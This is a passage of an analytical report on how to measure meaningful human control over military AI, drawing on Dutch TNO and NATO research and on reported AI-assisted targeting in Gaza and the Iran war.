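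A small drop in felt responsibility may be accurate. If the AI influenced some decisions, the participants' causal share was lower. It would be more worrying if they also felt less obliged to check the advice, and researchers cannot use a single rating of responsibility to distinguish that from a sense of having had less influence. They could start by comparing each participant's ratings with how often the advice changed that participant's first answer.

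## Testing whole human-machine teams: Dutch and NATO work

Ratings of responsibility and formulas for a person's share in a decision both describe one user working with one system, but military decisions usually involve more people. When soldiers search a damaged building with robots, a commander may have decided that morning which rooms the robots can enter, and engineers may have decided years earlier what the robots report as a weapon. If the robots follow the commander's order exactly, Douer and Meyer's formula gives the commander a score of 0, because the robots' data and programming explain everything they do.

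A test of the whole team can find control that a test of one user would miss. In a simulated search, researchers can change one fact, such as whether a family is hiding in the cellar, and see whether a robot or a soldier detects the family, whether the news reaches the person who has to decide, whether that person has time to think, and whether the robots then carry out the decision. If researchers tested only the soldier at the screen, they might fail a team that its commander controls well, or pass a team whose commander set careless limits.

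### All moral decisions for people, none for machines

Researchers at TNO, a Dutch research institute, have proposed a definition and methods for such tests. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) defines meaningful human control as people being able to make all moral decisions and machines making none. A moral decision is one that affects human values such as physical integrity, safety or privacy, either directly or further down the chain of command. Deciding not to act or leaving the decision to somebody else also counts. Van Diggelen later also led the interviews with twelve experts.

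People can decide only if they have enough time, information and awareness of the situation. A driver lacks these when a car suddenly hands back control in difficult motorway traffic. Machines may carry out moral decisions that people have already made, as a guided torpedo does when it hits the ship the crew selected as its target. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises a type of ship by its sound has less precise orders, and an unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat has vaguer ones still. Van Diggelen and colleagues see no clear boundary between these cases, so experts have to judge how much freedom the machine has in interpreting its orders.

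Unlike the official texts, this definition has a pass mark, since a single moral decision by a machine is a failure. But it is hard to apply to decision support systems, because it rules out autonomous machine behaviour that influences the outcome of a moral decision, and software that recommends targets is meant to do exactly that. Yet van Diggelen and colleagues also let people and machines share a moral task, such as when a military support system compares courses of action and estimates collateral damage. An assessor would therefore have to decide how much influence is acceptable, and could use measures of reliance to find out how much the system has.

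To design a team, they use "team design patterns", which are reusable ways of dividing work between people and machines. Suppose a drone is surveying an area at low altitude when civilians appear. Flying low gives a thorough picture, but flying higher protects the civilians' privacy. The team could handle this choice in several ways:

- A person watches the drone's images and takes over when civilians appear.
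- Before the flight, a person forbids the drone to fly low over civilians.
- A person sets limits in advance and also makes the final decision on the spot.
- The drone recognises that the situation is morally sensitive and asks a person to decide.
- The drone decides for itself, using a computer model of human values.

Each pattern needs its own test. If a person is watching, testers have to find out whether that person spots the civilians in time. If the drone is supposed to ask, they have to count the times it should have asked but didn't, which a log of its questions won't show. The last pattern seems to break the definition. Van Diggelen and colleagues report that some people consider it incompatible with meaningful human control, but suggest that people might still control such a machine indirectly if all its values came from humans.

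### A search for survivors in Maresland

For a project with the Dutch Ministry of Defence, the TNO researchers invented a peacekeeping mission in a country called Maresland. An explosion has damaged a block of flats, and nobody knows whether it was an accident or a terrorist attack. One team looks for victims, while another secretly gathers intelligence on possible attackers and tries to prevent a second explosion. Each team has three soldiers and five dog-shaped robots, which carry cameras, heat sensors, microphones and speakers but no weapons.

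The researchers identified three moral risks in advance: harm to civilians, invasion of residents' privacy, and danger to the soldiers. They deliberately left open how the teams would divide the decisions, so the table gives only one possible division.

| Moral decision | Who could make it | When | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether robots may search private homes | Commander | Before the mission | How likely it is that victims or attackers are inside |
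| Which victim to help first | Soldier | During the search | How badly each victim is hurt, and whether the robots have missed anyone |
| Whether to treat someone as hostile | Soldier | During the search | What the robot saw, and how often it makes mistakes |
| What a robot should do if it loses contact | Commander | Before the mission | What it might meet while nobody can reach it |

The choice between victims shows how a machine can affect a person's decision. Soldiers in the project expected such robots to measure heart rates and detect injuries. They also pointed out that a robot's camera is only about 70 centimetres above the ground, so it may miss a victim whom a standing person would see. If a robot finds two victims and misses a third, a soldier still makes the choice, but without knowing about the third. Testers could place a victim where a standing person would see them but the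 robot would not, and see whether anyone on the team checks.

### Three measures and eight soldiers

Van Diggelen and colleagues proposed three measures for laboratory tests. They then invited eight soldiers to walk through the Maresland mission in virtual reality, using a treadmill. A week later, the soldiers returned for a workshop on the values at stake.

| Measure | What it covers | What the project produced |
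|---|---|---|
| Experienced control | Whether people feel in control, according to questionnaires or interviews | Remarks about workload and about robots out of sight |
| Moral ability | Whether people have the expertise, time and awareness to decide well | Remarks about awareness, but no scores |
| Values evaluation | Whether the team's behaviour matches people's values, for instance by asking them afterwards | A map of the soldiers' values, but no ratings of the team's decisions |

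Several soldiers said control was important but should not increase their workload by making them approve many of the robots' actions. Soldiers also felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing. They also found it hard to tell friend from foe. In response, the researchers added requirements to limit communication and to show the robots' location and activities. These requirements can conflict, because each report from a robot takes some of a soldier's attention.

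The project succeeded as an early design exercise, but it did not measure control. It did not compare two ways of organising the team, so it does not show whether fewer approvals would have improved or weakened the soldiers' decisions. Researchers could test this by randomly varying how many approvals the robots request and how often they report, then counting the planted errors each team catches.

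The measure of experienced control has the same weakness as a trust rating, because people can feel in control when they are not. The soldiers saw trust as a critical condition for meaningful human control, since they would not rely on a robot's advice without it. But a soldier who distrusts a robot can still control it, for example by ordering it to stay outside.

Values evaluation comes closer to measuring control, since it compares what the team did with what people wanted. But people who look back on a mission know how it ended, and may approve of a reckless decision because it turned out well. Testers could reduce this problem by asking for a judgement before revealing the result. The evaluation also depends on whose values they ask about. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend including ethicists and representatives of civilians when analysing moral risks, but the values on their map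 came from the soldiers. One soldier said that troops who wanted to avoid all risk to themselves might as well have stayed at home. The residents of the flats would probably agree that soldiers should accept some risk, but they might rank their own privacy higher than the soldiers did.

### What NATO's researchers added

The shortage of tested measures extends beyond the Netherlands. In 2024, NATO's Science and Technology Organization (STO) held a symposium in Amsterdam on meaningful human control in information warfare. In its summary, the STO called for more research on how people and AI interact and for "robust evaluation metrics" for meaningful human control. *Team Metrics* (2024), a paper from the symposium, deals with groups of people who control several drones together and argues for measures of teaming, coordination and readiness that cover the whole team of people and machines. Such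 measures could reveal faults that individual scores miss, such as two skilled operators each assuming that the other is watching the same drone.

By the time of the symposium, a NATO research group had already spent several years on the subject. Its report, *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* (NATO STO, December 2025), classifies control by when people exercise it (in real time or beforehand), how many people do so (one or several), and whether it is direct or indirect. An indicator that suits one combination may be useless for another. For instance, the time an operator takes to press a stop button does not measure the quality of an order that a planning staff wrote the day before.

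The group identified 17 possible methods of ensuring control, according to Nordic Defence Sector, a trade publication. They include design guidelines, measures of situational awareness and training for organisations. The group concluded that no single method works everywhere. It also proposed a "holistic bowtie model", which relates methods at the level of the individual, the system, the organisation and society.

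The model's main contribution to measurement is the idea that methods at different levels affect one another. A display that shows every robot's position may help a soldier who has five to watch and overwhelm one who has twenty, and the organisation decides how many each soldier gets. Researchers who test the display alone could therefore get a result that does not hold in another unit. But they cannot test every combination, because seventeen methods make 136 pairs as well as many larger groups, so they need a theory of which methods are likely to interact.

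### Deciding which decisions are moral

To check that people make all the moral decisions, testers first need a list of those decisions. Van Diggelen and colleagues propose making this list by taking soldiers, ethicists and others through a detailed scenario, including versions in which things go wrong, and marking the points where values conflict. In their example, having a robot inspect a house for terrorist activity sacrifices the residents' privacy for the community's safety, so a person has to make that choice.

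Their definition is so broad that the list could become very long. A robot that takes the left corridor instead of the right one reaches some victims sooner and others later, which affects their safety. The robots would be of little use if every such turn needed a human decision, so someone has to decide which effects are too small or too uncertain to count.

Two panels could easily find different numbers of moral decisions in the same recording of a mission. If one panel finds 12, of which people made 10, and another finds 20, of which people made 12, the human share is 83 per cent according to the first panel and 60 per cent according to the second. Before using such a score, researchers should have several panels mark the same recording and report how far they agree.

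Some moral decisions also look purely technical until circumstances change. *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI* (Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven, 2023), from a second group at TNO, gives an invented example. Small drones carrying grenades are attacking a United Nations compound while refugees walk towards it. The commander sends up a camera drone to see which attackers she can shoot down without endangering the refugees. Then she learns that insurgents are gathering rocket artillery in a nearby village. Sending the camera drone there would normally be a routine order, but now it would mean giving up the defence against the attacking drones. A panel that met before the mission could have missed this decision.

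### Control in advance and control by many people

A commander who decides before a mission has time to think but must guess what the team will meet, while someone who decides during the mission knows more but may have only seconds. Van Diggelen and colleagues therefore recommend making as many moral decisions as possible beforehand and still letting people make late changes.

They also suggest what to measure. People who exercise control in advance must be able to predict the moral situation accurately enough. Testers could ask a commander to write instructions for the robots, run ten varied missions, and count how many of the resulting moral choices the instructions covered. They could then show the commander what the robots did in each case and ask whether that was what the instructions meant. If the instructions did not cover a locked bedroom and a robot went in, whoever programmed its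 default behaviour made that choice.

Such tests are easiest when the system is used in a limited range of situations. The Goalkeeper is a ship's gun that can fire at missiles automatically, but it does so only in open water and against fast incoming missiles, where targets are clear and falling debris does less harm. An inspector can check those limits against the ship's position and the gun's settings. Far more unexpected things can happen during a search of a block of flats, and the soldiers in the Dutch project said that missions seldom go entirely to plan.

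When many people share control, it is harder to know whom to test. Van Diggelen and colleagues cite an analysis that divides military decisions into 24 stages, from the political choice to go to war to the attack itself. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, criticises Kwik's five-part scheme for concentrating on the operator and leaving out others who influence a weapon. He describes an alternative from research on automated driving, a model that scores how much meaningful control each person involved can exert. For a military team, that could show where control is possible, but observers would still have to find out whether people used it.

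Some human control can be observed only over weeks. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between people who correct single outputs in real time, people who look for patterns across many cases, and people who enforce rules and contracts. Suppose the robots sometimes mistake walking sticks for rifles. Each soldier may see this once and correct it, while an analyst who reviews 200 searches recognizes a recurring fault and has the software changed. A test of one mission would miss the analyst's contribution. Researchers could include it by running a series of missions and checking whether a fault that appears in the first still occurs in the tenth.

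### Failures too rare for a trial

The most serious errors may be too rare to appear in laboratory experiments. If eight teams each complete one mission without a serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as 31 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. To show that the rate is below one in a thousand, researchers would need about 3,000 missions in a row without a serious error, which is far more than an army would run with teams of soldiers in a simulation.

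Researchers can learn more by studying the machine and the people separately. They might run the robots' software alone on recorded images and find that it mistakes an unarmed resident for an armed one once in every 500 cases. They could then plant 20 such mistakes in exercises. If the soldiers miss two of them, the estimated rate of uncorrected mistakes is 1 in 5,000.

That figure rests on only 20 planted mistakes, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 1,600 to 1 in 40,000. The calculation also assumes that soldiers catch real mistakes as often as planted ones. In an exercise they may see several mistakes within an hour, but on operations they may see none for months and stop looking. Experience could also help, since van Diggelen and colleagues expect people who know a system well to predict its behaviour better. A short trial cannot show which effect is stronger, so some tests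 should take place after a unit has used the system for months.

### Judging the process or the harm

The tests proposed so far mostly examine the process, such as who decided, when and with what information. Gaube and colleagues instead judge human oversight by its results, and call it effective if it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. People can achieve this by taking over when the AI reaches its limits, detecting and correcting its errors, or, most ambitiously, working with it so well that they do better together than either would alone.

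Suppose researchers simulate the search 1,000 times under each of three arrangements. Residents come to harm in 20 searches by robots alone, 30 by soldiers alone and 12 by soldiers and robots together. Compared with robots alone, the soldiers' oversight prevented harm in 8 searches. This reduction depends partly on the robots, because if they caused harm in only two searches on their own, equally careful soldiers could prevent harm in at most two.

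People who live in the flats have good reason to prefer this kind of measure, because a team can follow every procedure and still hurt them. Gaube and colleagues note that human oversight sometimes introduces errors and biases of its own. For example, a soldier with plenty of time, training and information who keeps wrongly overruling the robots could still get full marks for moral ability, and the problem would show up only in the results.

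Elands and colleagues go further and use harm to assess whether a system is under meaningful human control. In their method, a group that includes lawyers, ethicists, military users, engineers and non-governmental organisations first agrees on the goals and values for a mission. Testers then check, for example in simulations, whether unintended harm stays below an acceptable level in many situations. Governments could use this procedure to set the threshold that their official texts lack. However, Elands and colleagues propose no figure for the threshold and report no trial of the method. They also acknowledge that no institution exists to decide whether the right people are in the group.

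Their example of the compound shows that harm figures don't measure whether anyone made a decision. When the commander loses the picture from her camera drone, she can keep shooting and risk hitting refugees, cease fire and let the attackers through, or switch her defences to automatic. The automatic system still receives the camera drone's data and will not attack drones above people, but it is less accurate than a skilled operator. She switches it on. If simulations show that this choice hurts the fewest people, it passes a test of harm. But the figures would be the same if a technician had switched the system on by accident, without anyone deciding to use it.

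A test of the process can distinguish the commander from the technician, because the commander knew the options and their risks and had the authority to choose. It is less clear whether she controls each shot that follows. If her order not to shoot drones above people is precise enough, the system is carrying out her decision. But if the system often has to guess whether a shape on the ground is a person, then however few people it hurts, it is making its own moral decisions under van Diggelen and colleagues' definition.

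The reason for involving people determines which measure should count for more. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, another paper from the Amsterdam symposium, lists performance, resilience, safety, legality and ethical commitments among the reasons. If a government wants people involved only for safety, it should judge them by the harm they prevent, and remove them where they prevent none. If the law requires a person to assess an attack, low harm does not make up for skipping the assessment. Meaningful human control requires people to have real influence on the use of force, so a team that fails on process does not meet that standard even if it harms nobody, perhaps because its machine is safe.

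Researchers can still use harm figures to decide which parts of the process are worth measuring. If teams with 60 seconds for each decision prevent no more harm than teams with 30, lack of time probably wasn't the problem. Awareness of the robots is worth including as an indicator if teams prevent much more harm once they can see where every robot is.

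## Targeting in Gaza and Iran: what evidence from real operations can show

Outsiders studying a war have to rely on interviews, official statements and whatever figures an army releases, whereas researchers running a simulation know which recommendations are wrong and can watch what each person does with them. One of the best-known figures from Gaza is that Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds on each person whom an AI system called Lavender had marked as a suspected militant.

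### Where the 20 seconds came from

The figure comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call. Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. By their account, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and at its peak it marked 37,000 people as potential targets.

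Only one officer, whom Abraham calls B., gave the figure of 20 seconds. B. was describing one step, checking that a suspected junior militant was male, for instance by listening to his voice. Somebody still had to examine the expected harm to civilians before a strike. The summary at the top of Abraham's article leaves out the later step and presents the 20 seconds as the time spent before authorising a bombing. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) then attributes the figure to the newspapers' "intelligence sources", in the plural.

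The claim that people checked only whether the target was male has broader support than the 20-second figure, because Abraham attributes it to several officers. They say this was the only human check on whether a junior suspect was a militant. Fortune (2024) reports that +972 shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's coverage isn't independent confirmation.

Israel's military, the IDF, rejected the claims in a response to the Guardian. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied using AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It also said that its directives require analysts to verify targets independently and its procedures require an individual assessment of the civilian harm expected from each strike.

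The denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture, quoted by Abraham, in which the head of a military data science centre said that his team ranks the results and sets a threshold. The statement about directives may well be true, but a directive establishes only what officers were supposed to do. The IDF gave no figures on how long analysts took or how many names they rejected.

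Kahn and colleagues doubt the claim for a different reason. In a footnote, they call the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide "likely incorrect". They cite Dwoskin's *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (2024), a Washington Post investigation that drew on interviews with more than a dozen people and reported that vetting a recommendation could take from three minutes to five hours.

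That range contradicts the idea that 20 seconds was the rule, but the same article supports much of Abraham's account. Two people told the Post that the military used to require two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, and cut this to one when the war began. A soldier said that some poorly trained troops attacked people without confirming the predictions. Another person said that at certain times officers had to confirm only that the target was male.

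The footnote therefore goes further than its source. The Post's reporting shows that practice varied, which is consistent with a 20-second check for some junior suspects. Interviews can establish that a practice existed, but not how common it was. The two sets of anonymous sources may also overlap, so the person who told the Post about the male-only check could be B.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that human commanders accepted. Abraham's sources say that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender had identified people's affiliation with Hamas correctly in 90 per cent of cases. The army then allowed officers to rely on the list. If commanders had already accepted that one name in ten would be wrong, that decision would explain the very short checks.

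Experts in law and AI warfare who spoke to +972 Magazine also attributed the deaths in Gaza to human decisions. On this view, commanders had considerable control over the targeting policy, while an officer like B. had almost none over each case. B. said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Whether people were in control therefore depends on the standard used. Control over the policy could count as human involvement across the lifecycle, but it would not meet Article 36's call for control over individual attacks.

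### Why seconds per approval is a weak measure

A short approval can come at the end of a long process. According to the Post, before a target could enter Israel's database, analysts had to confirm it with at least two independent sources, and a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate it. An officer who then approved a strike in 20 seconds might have been relying sensibly on these checks. But the approval would also take 20 seconds if nobody had done them, so an investigator has to time every stage, or at least know what happened at each one.

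A check's value depends more on which errors it can detect than on how long it takes. Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 20 of those 100 are women. Checking that each target is male catches those 20 errors and misses the other 80, however long the officer spends on it. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose because a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. Requiring officers to spend at least three minutes on each target would have exposed those mistakes only if they used the time to find out who had the phone.

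The check on the sample has a similar weakness, because its result applied only to the score threshold in use at the time. At that threshold, if the sample contained 300 names, 90 per cent accuracy would have had a margin of error of three or four percentage points, which is precise enough for most purposes. But B. said that on days without enough targets, the army attacked people with lower scores. Lowering the threshold brings in people who look less like known militants, so the error rate probably rose. An investigator would need a new sample for each threshold.

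A long review may also lack independent information. One soldier told the Post that his unit had to estimate how many civilians remained near about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The software estimated the number of people in a district from the mobile phones connected to a nearby mast, then divided it by the number who normally lived there. If the result was 25 per cent or less, the display showed green and a commander could consider bombing. If a district's 1,000 residents were all still at home, but 500 were children without phones and 250 were adults whose phones had run out of power, the software would count 250 people and show green. Spending longer on the display would not help a commander discover that nobody had left.

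Former officials told the Post that intelligence reports did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. A senior commander who carefully compared two reports that agreed might therefore have been reading the output of the same algorithm twice. The commander would have believed the check was diligent, and the time spent on it would have suggested the same.

### Maven: fewer people and faster strikes

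The figures for the US Maven Smart System describe staffing and speed. Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2024 study by Probasco, write that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. With 20 people, the corps performed about as well as a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 support staff in the Iraq war that began in 2003.

How this gain in efficiency affects human judgement depends on what the 2,000 people did. If most of them collected, copied and passed on information, the 20 who remain may think about each target as carefully as their predecessors did. But if hundreds of them compared sources and questioned doubtful reports, the army may have lost those checks.

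The number of staff and the number of targets together limit how much time staff can spend on each target. Twenty people who each work 12 hours a day have 240 working hours between them. If they handle 100 targets a day, they can spend an average of at most 2.4 working hours on each, and if they handle 1,000, about 14 minutes.

For the 2026 war with Iran, even this limit on review time can't be calculated without knowing how many people reviewed targets. An opinion article in War on the Rocks divides 24 hours by 1,000 strikes, a widely cited figure for the campaign's daily pace, and gets about 86 seconds per decision. But if 50 teams worked in parallel, each would have 72 minutes per strike.

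Maven's general role in that war is fairly well established. US officials have said that they used it to identify and bomb targets, and War on the Rocks describes it as running Anthropic's Claude and helping to generate and prioritise them. Kahn and colleagues relay reporting that information reached senior commanders within minutes instead of hours or days, but this doesn't show how long commanders spent considering it. Faster delivery could give them more time to think, or their superiors could use the time saved to demand more strikes. None of these accounts includes the number of recommendations people rejected, which would be more informative than the number of targets they hit.

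Reliable sources do not establish whether AI played any part in the war's most notorious strike. A Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February, the first day of the war. It killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. Military Times reports that US military investigators thought US forces were probably responsible, and that more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether it had used Maven to identify the school as a target. The Pentagon had not released its findings by the time of a congressional hearing in September 2026. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, call it "increasingly certain" that Claude identified the school, but their evidence is a Substack post and a Guardian article whose headline suggests that AI was wrongly blamed.

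### The hearing and the missing data on civilian harm

Five witnesses testified to members of Congress at that hearing, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told them, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She argued that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system.

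Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace asked to what extent the Pentagon was checking the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. He proposed reviewing operations afterward to establish whether AI-assisted systems had identified the intended targets and whether their errors had contributed to civilian deaths. Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch said that information about military AI has often come from journalists and whistleblowers instead of governments. Abraham's article, which was among the documents submitted to the hearing, is an example.

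The Pentagon had been planning a database that would have stored reports of civilian harm in a standard format and could have supplied some of the data Feldstein wanted. The Department of Defense's Office of Inspector General, or DoD OIG (2026), examined the department's 2022 plan for reducing and responding to civilian harm. The plan contained 133 actions under 11 objectives, and the department had not fully achieved any of the objectives by the end of September 2025. The Army had stopped funding the database. Its developers had completed three of five preliminary versions but did not deliver it on the planned date of 1 October 2025.

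The Intercept (2026) reports that on the day the inspector general's findings appeared, the top US commander in the war with Iran said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The database would have given investigators one place to compare reports from different units and look for repeated errors, though it would not have shown by itself who was inside a building.

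DoD OIG also found problems with the department's record of its own progress. Units reported their own progress, and a Pentagon policy official said the resulting data was incomplete and inaccurate. The Joint Staff replied that it had checked the reports against documents. The inspectors could not use the data to resolve this disagreement because officials had refused them access to the tool that stored it.

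In 2021, the same office concluded that US Central Command, which later used Maven against Iran, followed the required procedures before strikes, but that its reviews of civilian casualties might contain errors and omissions. Without complete records, the command could not show that its units had followed policy.

A former chief of harm assessments at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence called the 2026 report a "whitewash" in The Intercept. Just Security notes concerns about the independence of the office that wrote it, whose previous head lost the job suddenly and whose new head has ties to the Trump administration. These concerns are a reason to suspect that the problems are worse than reported, since an office under political pressure would be unlikely to exaggerate them.

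### Records that would allow an outside assessment

An outside assessor would need records of individual decisions. The table lists the most useful ones and the ways in which each could mislead.

| Record | What an assessor could learn | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected recommendations, and what later happened to each target | Whether people refuse, and whether others respect the refusal | A low rejection rate can mean accurate software or passive officers |
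| Evidence each officer viewed, with its origin | Whether the check went beyond the software's own data | An officer can open a file without weighing it |
| Reasons, written at the time of the decision | Whether the officer considered facts specific to the target | Officers can copy standard wording |
| Thresholds and rules in force | Which errors commanders accepted in advance | Staff may not follow the rules |
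| Later outcomes | Whether mistaken recommendations led to strikes | Nobody may know who was there |

Records of refusals are especially easy to overlook. The hearing opened with an example from Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2004, when Nick Ellison, a US Army squad leader, came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He saw panic in one man's face and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. A list of attacks would leave out Ellison's decision, although he clearly used judgement.

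Two proposals in Washington would create some of these records. A House bill from July 2026 would require commanders, for five years, to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). An inspector could check compliance with this rule far more easily than whether judgement was "appropriate", provided every report shows where its information came from. In the Israeli system the Post describes, senior commanders could not have told which sources were free of AI. Another clause would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for lethal uses of AI. Because of the word "or", an approval button might satisfy it.

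At the hearing, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties should state whether AI was involved. A yes-or-no answer would soon be uninformative, because so many personnel use Maven that the answer could nearly always be yes. The reports would be more useful if they described what the software contributed, such as whether it nominated the target or only displayed a map, and who checked that contribution.

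Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, warned that it can be hard to reconstruct how a complex AI system reached a recommendation. This is a serious obstacle to repairing the software, but it matters less for assessing human control, which depends mainly on what people saw, did and could have changed. A review of a mistaken US strike in Kabul in 2021, cited in War on the Rocks, reconstructed what the analysts saw and assumed. Investigators could do the same for officers who use AI, even if they can't explain how the software reached its recommendations.

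### Secrecy and missing ground truth

Armies have good reasons to keep some of these records secret. The Post reports that frequently changing phone numbers could raise a person's Lavender score. Militants who knew this could keep the same number, so the software would miss more of them. But secrecy prevents outsiders from resolving disputes like the one over the 20 seconds. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that nobody can fully judge the reported claims unless the IDF gives access to its systems. In Israel, describing military technology without government approval is a crime, which helps explain why so many of the sources are anonymous.

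Inspectors with security clearance can partly overcome this problem. DoD OIG plans to examine whether US forces in Southern Command's area, which covers much of Latin America, followed the six phases of the Joint Targeting Cycle. That evaluation could show whether staff skipped a step, but not whether they thought carefully at each one. The public may learn little from such work. In February 2026 the same office issued a classified advisory on targeting terminology, with no redacted version. Without identifying any target, an army could still publish how many recommendations it received and rejected each month and how often officers consulted a source other than AI.

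Full access would still not show who was in a targeted building. When officers decide not to attack someone, usually nobody goes back to find out whether that person was a militant. Ellison's soldiers were close enough to find out who the men were, so he learned that he had been right.

The gap makes it impossible to calculate the most useful indicator, the share of wrong recommendations that people reject. Suppose officers receive 1,000 recommendations and reject 60, and investigators later establish that 50 of the 60 were wrong. The officers caught half of the errors if another 50 wrong recommendations were among the 940 they approved, but 83 per cent if only ten were. Investigators would have to examine a random sample of the approved cases as thoroughly as the rejected ones, and in a war zone they may not be able to reach the places or the witnesses.

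Some disputes are over who counts as an operative. One of Abraham's sources asked whether the term covers someone who helps Hamas without a salary, or who used to belong to it. Another said that the data used to train Lavender included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. An accuracy figure of 90 per cent depends on the definition the checkers used. If that definition was too broad, someone they counted as correctly identified could still have been a civilian under the law of war.

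### How people adapt to being measured

Gaza already provides an example of people responding to pressure to raise a number. B. told Abraham that superiors constantly demanded more targets and shouted at the staff, and that lowering the score threshold produced more names. At times the definition of a militant became so broad that the list filled with police officers and civil defence workers. Another officer said he once added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. If superiors judge officers by the number of targets they supply, officers have a reason to include doubtful ones.

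Measures of control could distort behaviour in the same way. If an army required officers to reject 5 per cent of recommendations, they might reject the least important targets instead of the most doubtful. Officers who had to give reasons could let a language model write them. Outcome data are open to worse manipulation, because a unit can reduce its count of confirmed civilian deaths by investigating fewer reports.

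Auditors could make this harder by choosing past cases at random and asking the officers to explain their decisions before telling them the outcome. They could also interview people who had no stake in the approval, such as the analysts who supplied the intelligence. Officers who expect to face charges will still word their answers to protect themselves legally. An army may get more honest records if it uses the audits only to correct its procedures and leaves suspected crimes to a separate investigation. But families of the dead could reasonably object if evidence from the audits never reached a court.
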